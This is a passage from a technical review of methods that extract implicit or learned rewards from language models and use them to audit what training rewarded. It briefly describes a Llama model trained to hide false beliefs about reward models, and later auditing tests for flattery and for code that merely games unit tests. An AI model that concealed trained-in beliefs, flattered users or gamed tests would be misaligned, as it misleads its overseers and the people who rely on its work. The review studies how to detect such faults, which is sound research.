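| *RewardBench* | Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 56.3 | 60.1 | Lin and colleagues |
| *RewardBench* | Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 68.5 | 61.6 | Lin and colleagues |
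| *RewardBench* | Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 69.4 | 63.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | Tulu 2.5 13B | Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | RM-Bench paper |
| RM-Bench | Tulu 2.5 13B | HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | RM-Bench paper |
| RM-Bench | Tulu 2.5 13B | StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | RM-Bench paper |
| RM-Bench | Tulu 2.5 13B | Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | RM-Bench paper |
| RMGAP | Tulu 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 62.7 | 55.4 | Zhou and Li |

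The main counterexample is *RM-Bench* (2024), in which the implicit reward did 2 to 5 points better for all four preference datasets. Its test covers chat, math, code and safety, so many of the pairs differ in subject from the training data. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards do well when the subject changes. The preference data and the base model also matter. After training on HH-RLHF, the explicit reward did better in one test and the implicit reward in the other, while after training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward did better in both.

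The explicit reward does clearly better on the newest of these benchmarks, from May 2026. Zhou and Li test whether models can tell which of several styles suits a prompt. The explicit Tulu 3 model picked the best of four responses 39% of the time and the implicit one 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best explicit model in the study reached 49%.

Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. It did 59% and 56% of the time for the two DPO models in the study, compared with 60% for the most consistent explicit reward model. This fits the token-based explanation, because rewording a prompt leaves the response tokens unchanged. However, a consistent ranking can still be wrong.

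Implicit rewards also depend on having the right reference model. *RM-Bench* found that accuracy fell to 45–54%, roughly chance, without a reference model. *RewardBench* found that even using a similar but different base model as the reference reduced a DPO reward's accuracy to about chance. A poor result may therefore mean only that the tester used the wrong reference model.

### Can better training close the gap?

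Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that a few tokens can dominate an implicit reward. In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, before multiplying by β. But the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10, so training had made that token about 22,000 times less probable. In a 300-token response whose other tokens average +0.03, one such token makes the total negative.

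Im and colleagues' remedy penalizes changes in the two responses' combined probability, after correcting for length. DPO can still move probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, but the penalty limits how much it can make both less likely. When the Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the implicit reward's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2% on new pairs from that dataset and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, a dataset it hadn't seen. On HH-RLHF, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.6% to 58.7%. OLMo-7B, another open model, gained between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Im and colleagues didn't train explicit reward models for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gap with them this closes.

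Another approach is to separate the reward from the text generator. Q-RM, proposed by Pan and colleagues, learns token-level Q-values directly from preferences and needs no reference model. It is useful for developers who want a better reward for future training, but it doesn't help determine what an existing model's training rewarded, because it is a separate network with its own errors. The training changes proposed by Gao and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues have the same limitation, since they produce new models and don't correct the scores of old ones.

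### When a low score reflects the wording

Suppose an examiner scores two replies to a user who wants to stop taking a prescribed drug: "Check with your doctor first" and "I'd run that past whoever prescribed it". The second reply might get a much lower implicit reward because the training data contained the first phrase but not the second, or because one unusual token accounts for most of the difference. The lower reward therefore doesn't show that training discouraged caution.

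In the experiment with agreement and disagreement, an examiner who used only paraphrased responses would have concluded that training rewarded disagreement, when it had rewarded agreement. Scores for a single wording of each answer are therefore weak evidence. It is safer to write several versions of each answer and check whether scores differ more between meanings than between wordings, and whether the difference between meanings remains when the few most extreme tokens are removed.

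These experiments used fixed sets of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself writes. The scores may therefore be more reliable for wordings that the model often uses.

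## Do the logits reflect what a model represents about future success?

Suppose a language model is shopping online for a user, and its logits are higher for clicking on one product than on another. One might conclude that the model predicts that clicking on the first product will lead to a better purchase. That conclusion could rest on any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the logits are optimal soft Q-values for some reward. This is true of every model, even a random one, so we can't learn anything about the purchase from it. A stronger claim is that they are Q-values for this task's reward, so that a higher logit means a better final purchase. Researchers can test this by comparing the logits with what happens after each click. The strongest claim is that the model internally estimates how well each click will turn out and that its logits express this estimate. A model that copies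 an expert shopper could have higher logits for good products without estimating anything. A model could also estimate success accurately and still click on the wrong product.

### Training logits to be Q-values for a task

Q-learning is a standard way to learn Q-values from recorded behavior. For each recorded action, it moves *Q*(*s,a*) toward *r*(*s,a*) + *V*(*s′*), using the network's current estimate of *V*(*s′*). *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) argues that applying this update directly to a language model's logits is ineffective.

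One problem is the starting point. Suppose every response earns zero reward. The reference model is then already optimal under the KL penalty, so training should leave it unchanged. But if $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the log-sum-exp of the reference model's logits, those logits have a Bellman error at each token except the last of

$$\beta\,\big[v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s') - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big]$$

If the log-sum-exp is 20 before a token and 23 after it, the error is 3β, even though the probabilities are already right. Next-token training doesn't make these errors zero. The logits are exact Q-values for a reward function that assigns −3β to that token, but the task's actual reward for it is zero.

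Updates that look one token ahead are also slow because each one carries the final reward back by only one token. In a 300-token response, the first token would receive no information about the outcome until roughly the 300th update.

ShiQ (short for "Shifted-Q") measures the logits relative to the reference model's and connects every position directly to the final reward. For a response with reward *R*, it minimizes

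$$\sum_t \left( R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\big[v(s_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big] \right)^2$$

where $y_{\ge t}$ is the rest of the response from position *t*, and *v* is the log-sum-exp of the trained model's logits. If this is zero for every possible response, the policy is optimal and the last term equals the soft value of each state. In the two-token example, the log-sum-exp after a first A would end up 1.434 above the reference model's. ShiQ therefore gives the level of the logits a meaning that it doesn't have after ordinary training.

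Clavier and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the method reached about the same reward as CoPG, an earlier method that needs two responses per prompt, and a higher reward than DPO. It did better than both CoPG and DPO on a test of multi-step function calls, where rewards also arrive during the conversation, though the test set had only 40 samples. Removing either the correction to the starting point or the direct link to the final reward made results worse.

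The researchers didn't run the fully naive version on a language model because it required too much compute, so the evidence against it is indirect. A variant that applied the equation only once per response, at the prompt, did as well as full ShiQ on the single-turn dialogues, so accurate Q-values at every token may not explain why the responses improved there.

### Putting values in the probabilities or in a second network

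Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, store Q-values in a model's token probabilities instead of its logits. They scale rewards so that the total never exceeds 1, and calculate a target for each recorded token:

$$w = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a' \mid s')}$$

Here *p* is the model in training (a slowly updated copy supplies the value in the target), and $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is another copy that imitates the recorded behavior. With a vocabulary of *n* tokens, training then maximizes

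$$w \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{n-1} \sum_{b \ne a} \log p(b \mid s)$$

When *w* is 1, this is ordinary next-token training. When *w* is small, most of the weight goes to the other tokens.

Probabilities can't equal Q-values in general, because probabilities must sum to 1 and ten different openings might each succeed 90% of the time. Hong and colleagues prove that $p$ lies between $Q^*\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ and $Q^*$, except for tokens with negligible Q-values. If a token has a Q-value of 0.5 and appears 20% of the time in the data, $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. If it appears only 0.1% of the time, the lower limit is 0.0005, so a low probability is weak evidence of a low Q-value.

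The method chooses tokens by multiplying $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ by an exponential of *p*, so it has to run both models. Clavier and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee the optimal policy even if training is perfect.

Hong and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning. In Twenty Questions, where each question that isn't a correct guess loses a point, it scored −13.1, compared with −17.3 for supervised fine-tuning and −14.2 for ILQL, which learns values in a new output layer. When they used only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, the method's advantage over ILQL grew with the size of the pretrained model. Pretrained probabilities thus seem to be a good starting point for learning values, but this doesn't mean that they are already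 values.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, leave the language model unchanged and train a second network to guide it. For problems with right and wrong answers, the second network only has to learn *p*(*s,a*), the reference model's chance of success after each token, because this determines the soft Q-value. The guided policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\big[1 - p(s,a) + p(s,a)\,e^{1/\beta}\big]$$

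To collect training data, the guided policy writes the beginning of a solution and the reference model finishes it. The network then learns to predict whether the answer was correct, using ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers repeat this once with the improved policy. The targets are actual outcomes, whereas in Q-learning they depend on the network's own estimates.

With a 1-billion-parameter guide, Llama 3 8B improved from 69.1% to 78.4% on grade-school math problems. A guide of the same size raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on the harder MATH problems. An earlier method, which uses the plain chance of success as the Q-value, reached 77.8% with Llama 3 8B on the grade-school problems but moved further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 6.39 compared with 2.65 for *Q♯*. This may be because the earlier method responds more strongly to differences in the chance of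 success. At β = 0.1, raising that chance from 20% to 60% multiplies a token's weight by 55 in the earlier method and by 3 in *Q♯*.

Zhou and colleagues also studied a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. After next-token training, the model picked a first step at random and followed that path to its end, so with five paths it was right about 20% of the time. Two methods that update the model itself, REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, did no better, and the DPO variant's accuracy fell to zero. *Q♯* reached nearly perfect accuracy. A perfect next-token predictor would have predicted the right first step, but this model's logits for that step contained almost no information about success, so *Q♯* needed a separate network to supply it.

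### When the better action is decodable but not chosen

A model's hidden representations may contain information about success even if its logits don't reflect it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, without any further training.

In their Grid task, the model has to reach a goal on a 5×5 map within 24 moves. It can see only the four neighboring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The researchers scored each move by the length of the shortest remaining path, treating unseen cells as free. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden representation just before it answers.

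In WebShop, the reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches the instructions. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards. The probe had to predict which of two products had the higher average. The table compares the probe's choices with the model's own, as percentages of the states tested.

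| Task | Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid | Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

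Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. In Grid, the probe was right in at least about 98% of states, and the models were right in 41% to 64%. In WebShop, the probe was right 80% to 84% of the time, while the models were right about half the time, which is close to chance for a choice between two products. The WebShop labels are also less reliable, because averaging over 40 attempts can rank two similar products in the wrong order.

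This is strong evidence against reading these models' logits as Q-values for the task. In a third to more than half of the Grid states, the model preferred a worse move. Someone who read its preferences as estimates of success would conclude that it didn't represent which move was better, but a simple calculation on its hidden representation identified the better one.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

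A standard objection to probes is that they can find information that a model doesn't use. That fits Luo and colleagues' main claim, but the objection also raises doubts about whether the model estimates success at all. The probe learned from correct scores on 1,200 maps, and the prompt contains the map, the position and the goal. The hidden representation might hold only those three things, and the probe might combine them in a way that the model never does.

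The probe's accuracy where obstacles forced a detour is evidence that the model itself does some of the computation. Straight-line rules fail in these cases, and the probe is only a weighted sum, so it can't search for a path. But on such a small map, a weighted sum of the cells' contents might approximate the shortest path well. The researchers compared their probe with a rule based on distance. Comparing it with a probe trained directly on the list of cells would have been a harder test.

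Changing the hidden representation and observing the model's choices is a better test of whether the model uses the value that a probe decodes. When Luo and colleagues shifted the representation in the probe's direction, by an amount calibrated to the desired change in decoded value, the model's preferences barely changed. Larger shifts had the intended effect at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

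They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport. For Grid, they compared prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and measured how the hidden representation changed along with the decoded values. Adding the corresponding change at later layers moved preferences toward the better action more consistently. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

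They then used the probe to identify the better action and the new method to push the model toward it. The success rate in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. In WebShop, the average reward rose by between 0.03 and 0.09.

These gains don't show that the models normally use an estimate of value to choose actions. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so the steering added outside information. Blocking a cell also changes the model's representation of the map, and the edit may work by altering that representation rather than the values. In Grid, the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with valid ones, which could explain part of the gain if the unsteered runs lacked this correction.

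### A signal of being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a more general signal of whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. This corresponds to the value of a state, *V*, rather than to the Q-values of different actions. The next-token probabilities alone don't determine *V*.

The researchers began with 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only a score of +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, so the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule. They ran the conversations through Qwen and took the first paragraph after the discovery. The value axis is the average hidden representation of the tokens in that paragraph after the player satisfies the rule (by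 writing the dash, for example), minus the average for the tokens before. It also separated the two groups almost perfectly for 25 new rules.

Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether it thought its answers to AIME competition problems were correct. The model's position on the axis just before it replied helped predict whether it would usually say yes. Solutions in which the model changed course, with words like "Wait", had lower values on average, and the value dropped when the change occurred.

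Shifting the representation along the axis toward higher value also made the model more likely to predict that an unfinished solution would succeed and less likely to change course, and it made the model write shorter code with fewer comments. Shifting it toward lower value had the opposite effects. When asked whether the answer would be incorrect, the model answered "yes" less often after a shift toward higher value, so the axis doesn't simply promote the word "yes".

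This is better evidence than a probe alone that the model uses the signal, but the signal may not be an estimate of success. The AIME tests compare it with the model's stated confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. On 225 programming problems, correct code scored higher than buggy code, but the axis separated the original code more clearly from a version with single-letter variable names than from a buggy version. Short names don't make a program fail, so the axis seems to respond partly to how good or familiar the code looks.

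The researchers also used DPO to train 50 models to pick a particular word from a list. That word had the highest value on the axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards, so in most trials another word still scored higher. Raising the value of a word in the user's list didn't make the model pick it more often. The axis seems to reflect the model's confidence in what it is already doing more than it determines what the model chooses. Most of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and Jiang and colleagues caution that the axis may include features specific to the guessing game.

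### Does the overall level of the logits contain a value?

If raw logits were soft Q-values, their log-sum-exp would be the value of the current state divided by β. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this quantity is related to outcomes. They call its negative the energy of a token position and treat high energy as a sign of uncertainty rather than of low value.

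In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made several attempts at each of many Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The experiment compared each puzzle's average energy under a frozen reference model with the variance of the rewards across attempts. The rank correlation was 0.54 for the tokens that stated the model's moves, which were about 4% of the total, and about zero for the reasoning before each move and for whole responses.

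Reward variance doesn't measure expected success, because it is zero both for puzzles the model always solves and for those it never solves. The direction of the correlation also counts against reading the log-sum-exp as a value. Even after reinforcement learning, the model solved only 26% to 38% of the puzzles. At such low success rates, puzzles the model solves more often usually have more variable rewards. If the log-sum-exp measured value, puzzles with more variable rewards should therefore have had lower energy, but they had higher energy. This argument assumes that the rewards mainly reflect whether the model solved the puzzle.

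The energy was still useful for training. He and colleagues gave less weight to reasoning tokens and more to high-energy action tokens. In WebShop, the resulting model bought a product that matched the instructions 36.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% when every token had equal weight. Using entropy instead of energy gave 30.9%. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, while energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. If repeated runs show the same difference, that level contains some useful information.

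## How can a learned reward be extracted and used to examine a model's values?

An examiner can extract a reward by comparing two versions of a model, by using the raw logits of one model, or by fitting a separate network to text that the model wrote. These methods require different kinds of access to the model, and a high score means something different in each.

| Procedure | What the examiner needs | What a high score means |
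|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio scores | Log-probabilities of chosen texts under the trained model and the reference model | Training made the text more likely |
| Endogenous reward | Every logit of one model at every step | The model is likely to write the text |
| Fitted reward network | Samples from the trained model and from a comparison model | The text looks more like the trained model's samples than the comparison model's |

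### Comparing two checkpoints

To get log-ratio scores, the examiner writes prompts and candidate answers, preferably with several wordings of each answer, and calculates the log-probability of every answer token under both checkpoints. An answer's score is the sum of the differences between the two checkpoints' log-probabilities, multiplied by β if β is known. The checkpoints need the same tokenizer, and the examiner should run them on the same software. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a different number format, attention implementation or serving engine can change a model's logits even when its weights stay the same.

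In the two-token example, assuming the wrong reference model made the wrong responses look best. In general, this mistake adds $\beta \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{wrong}})$ to an answer's score, a term unrelated to the training under examination. An older checkpoint isn't necessarily the wrong reference, though. Comparing a chat model with its pretrained version measures the combined effect of all the training in between. The effect of reinforcement learning alone can be isolated by using the checkpoint from just before that stage.

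The examiner also has to know which answers to test. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by searching the whole vocabulary. With the recommended settings, the method runs both checkpoints on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. These are also the tokens with the highest log-ratio scores at that position. The method then counts how often each token appears in the lists.

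They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favor recipes with chocolate. For passages in Spanish or in several languages, the tokens included color words, which matched a belief about Spanish responses.

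These tokens show what the training was about, but not necessarily what it favored. For example, "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, and the corresponding belief was that reward models *penalize* a certain feature in Kotlin code. An examiner would then have to compare pairs of responses that differ in that feature.

Formatting can also dominate the comparison. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems and tracked its internal features. The features that grew most represented formatting such as step breaks and the delimiters around formulas. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, while the share of correct answers, ignoring format, changed much less. *ReMiT* (2026) reports that differences in log-probability between a model trained with reinforcement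 learning and its base model are modest for most tokens and large for a few, and interprets those few as pivotal for reasoning. Du and colleagues' results are a reason to check first whether such tokens are only formatting.

### Using one model's logits

A token's endogenous reward is its Q-value minus the value of the next state, so the examiner needs the raw logits at that step and the next to calculate it. Log-probabilities are enough to rank whole responses to the same prompt.

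Reading the reward from a model's logits alone avoids errors from a poorly chosen reference model, but text can score highly just because it is common. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Google's Gemma models had to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and words like "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the resulting lists. The pretrained models also ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" high, but the chat versions and the reward models in the study did not. "Pizza" probably ranked high because people often give that answer to such questions online.

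### Fitting a reward network to samples

The remaining procedure doesn't need logits from the trained model being examined. The examiner collects responses to the same prompts from that model and a comparison model, usually the same model before training. The examiner then fits a reward that scores the trained model's responses higher than the comparison model's, using an open language model's hidden representations as features.

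If the examiner fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry formula and the network can represent any function, the best fit is

$$\hat R(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}$ is the comparison model and *c(x)* depends only on the prompt. The fitted network is thus an estimate of the log-ratio score, up to β, and a wrong comparison model causes the same error as a wrong reference model. In practice the two procedures generalize differently. A network that uses hidden representations may treat paraphrases alike, as explicit reward models did in the tests by Razin and colleagues, but it can detect only differences that its features encode. *IR³* (2026) argues that a separate network is also easier to take apart than an implicit reward.

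Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a variant of this procedure on models trained to avoid toxic language. Their max-margin method fits a reward to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a set amount, and penalizes a wrong order more heavily than it credits a right one. The reward is a weighted sum of the features in the base model's hidden representation, and fitting changes only those weights.

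In a small demonstration, Pythia-70M completed sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]". Reinforcement learning reduced the number of toxic adjectives from 151 out of 500 to zero. A reward fitted to the outputs from before and after training classified sentences with 75% precision and 90% recall, and its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40.

The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the text reports 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. These figures measure how well the fitted reward separates toxic from non-toxic sentences. They are weak evidence that the method recovers a reward from a model, because the reward seems to have been fitted to labeled online comments used in place of perfect model outputs. A classifier trained on such labels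 should recognize toxicity regardless of what the examined model had learned.

The accuracy of the smaller model is also uncertain. According to an appendix, its reward correctly classified 99.2% of non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of toxic ones. If the test set had equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would be 74.6%, about 10 points below the figure in the text.

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the fitted rewards. For the smaller model, the rate of toxic completions was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the fitted one. For the larger model, the rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The fitted reward matched the original in both cases, but the larger model is a weak test because the original reward had barely changed its behavior.

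Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many rewards fit about equally well. They saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during fitting. Eight had F1 scores above 0.80 but assigned different amounts of reward, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. All 60 came from the same data, so the differences between them reflect when fitting stopped, not whose preferences the model learned. This counts against their view that the variety is a strength because each version might reflect a different human preference.

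The larger model separated the two kinds of text more clearly, with average rewards about 2.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.9 for the smaller model. This comparison covers only two models, so the difference may not be a general effect of size.

### Estimating a range of rewards

Saving versions from a single run doesn't show how uncertain the reward is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead. Their reward is again a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(*y*). Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight follows a normal distribution around zero. They then update this distribution using pairs of responses, one from the trained model ($y^+$) and one from its baseline ($y^-$):

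$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\, \theta \cdot [\phi(y_i^+) - \phi(y_i^-)]\big)$$

Here α is a fixed scale. Weights that often score the trained model's response higher become more probable. The exact distribution over weights is too complicated to calculate, so a separate normal distribution for each weight is used as an approximation.

They split the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained against toxicity, the logarithm of the distribution's volume (the log-determinant of its covariance matrix) was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single-round version. Because the model has 2,048 features, this difference means that the variance of each weight was only about 29% lower on average. Accuracy in picking the trained model's response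 was 75.2% with five rounds and 76.0% with one.

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in five batches or all at once. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference in volume comes from the approximation. If the single-round version used fewer pairs, the difference mostly reflects the extra data. A narrow distribution also doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right form for the reward, and some ambiguities remain even with unlimited data.

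Bou and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty was informative by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance of a response's reward was higher for an example with keywords than for one without them in 86–88% of comparisons. The corresponding figure for a toxicity classifier's output was 55–58%. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data, but much of this correlation follows from how the variance is calculated. It is a sum of squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, so it grows as the features move away from their average. Both tests suggest that the method can flag unusual text on which its reward may be unreliable.

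A harder test was to retrain the baseline model on the extracted rewards. When trained on the average reward after the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards captured the toxicity part of the objective, but they could still differ from the original reward on everything else.

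The method was a little less accurate for helpfulness, at 72.5% for the same Llama model and 72.9% for one with 8 billion parameters. In both tasks, the researchers knew what the training had rewarded and chose prompts to match. Joselowitz and colleagues advise examiners of an unknown model to choose prompts that bring out the property they are looking for, so an examiner has to suspect a property before either method can confirm it.

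### Comparing values across model families

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in values without assuming what any training had rewarded. They asked 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency", such as "freedom" and "success", or with "communion", such as "love" and "friends".

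They began with ten explicit reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The log-probabilities of a small Gemma model and a small Llama model showed the same pattern, both in their chat versions and before any chat training.

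They then treated the log-ratio between the two chat models as an implicit reward, namely the one that would turn Gemma into Llama. Raw log-ratios gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they weighted each by the token's average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where *p* is Gemma's probability and *q* is Llama's. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only 0.0000035. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to favor ten words related to authority. The weighted score put all ten at the top, which the raw log-ratio failed to do.

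For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) and "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), just above the symbol that starts bold text (−0.51). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 and seven Llama 3 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The score covers only the first token, so it leaves out whatever Gemma writes after the bold symbol.

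Neither model is a trained version of the other, so this "reward" describes how they differ and was never a training signal. It also differs from the reward in the theory because the weighting hides tokens whose probability rose greatly but stayed small. *Diff Mining* can detect such tokens by counting them across thousands of positions.

To see whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on Qwen differed from those built on Gemma and Llama.

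When examiners fit a reward network using features from a pretrained model, that model can influence the fitted reward. For example, a reward fitted with Llama features might favor agency words partly because of Llama. Repeating the fit with features from another model family would help show which preferences belong to the examined model.

### What does "value" mean in these studies?

In all of these studies, a value is a tendency to give some texts a higher probability or score than others. This tendency can predict what a model will write in similar contexts, but a goal also involves choosing actions for their effects. A model with freedom as a goal would choose actions that increase people's freedom, and switch to others if those stopped working. A model that names "Freedom" as the greatest thing might still, as a scheduling assistant, give its user a rigid timetable.

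In the Llama model with false beliefs, a higher logit for "chocolate" could mean that the model tends to add chocolate to recipes, or just that it learned a claim about chocolate and reward models. Log-ratios on unrelated text can't distinguish these explanations, but asking the model for recipes could.

A test for goals would offer the model a choice between two actions with different consequences, then swap the consequences while keeping the wording of the actions the same. If the model's choice follows the consequence, that is evidence that the outcome matters to its decision. If the choice follows the wording, the extracted reward has measured a preference for certain text. Christian and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results show that the models answer questions about value differently, but not whether they act differently.

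### Looking inside explicit reward models

An examiner who has the explicit reward model used in training can study its internal calculations. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds on the fact that such a model's score is a weighted sum of its final hidden representation, which is itself a sum of contributions from each layer. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component. An implicit reward is harder to divide because every token in the vocabulary has its own output weights, and the score combines many positions and two networks.

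Even an exact division of the score among components doesn't show which ones matter. Nadaf tested two reward models on about 695 pairs of responses each. For every component, he replaced its activity on one response with its activity on the other, then compared the resulting change in score with the component's contribution to the score. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so a large contribution didn't predict a large effect. Other components may compensate for the change.

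An explicit reward model also shows only what the training signal favored, so the examiner would still need to compare its scores with the trained language model's log-ratios or behavior.

### When only the text is available

If a laboratory publishes neither logits nor earlier checkpoints, an outsider can still estimate the probabilities of short answers by asking the same question many times. The weighted score suits this approach because it depends mostly on common answers. Suppose one model answers "Freedom" in 600 of 1,000 samples and a comparison model does so in 200. The weighted score is 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would probably not appear in 1,000 samples, so sampling misses rare tendencies unless a prompt makes them common.

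Longer responses almost never repeat exactly, so the outsider would have to fit a reward network to samples. An older version of the same model, if the company still offers it, is a better comparison than another company's model. The result would describe the difference between two products, including any hidden instructions or filters the company added, so it couldn't isolate the effect of one training stage.

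The outsider needs the laboratory's help to isolate a stage, but may not need its weights. The laboratory could run the outsider's texts through the checkpoints from before and after that stage and return only the log-ratio scores. The outsider would have to trust that the laboratory used the right checkpoints.

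## Can an extracted reward show that a model was trained on the wrong objective?

An extracted reward is evidence of what training favored, so an auditor can show that the objective was wrong only by comparing the reward with a separate statement of what the developers wanted. Suppose an auditor calculates log-ratio scores for a coding assistant and finds that long answers with many comments score higher than short ones. The scores would be the same whether the developers favored those answers by mistake or because they wanted code that beginners could follow.

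*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified if it fails to rank outputs in the order the developers intended. Because only the order counts, log-ratio scores are enough to compare responses to one prompt, provided that the model is near its optimum and the reference model is known. Under those conditions, a single pair in the wrong order reveals a fault. Even if every tested pair is in the right order, the reward may still be wrong about a feature that nobody tested.

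The statement also has to be specific enough to rank the pair. "Be helpful" doesn't settle whether a padded answer is worse than a concise one, but a written rule, a set of human judgments or a stricter set of software tests could.

### Testing one feature at a time

To look for a particular fault, the auditor writes two responses to the same prompt that differ in one feature and compares their scores. In a test for length bias, one response repeats itself. In a test for flattery, one praises the user's question before giving the same answer. In a test for gaming unit tests, one program solves the problem and the other only returns the outputs that the tests check for.

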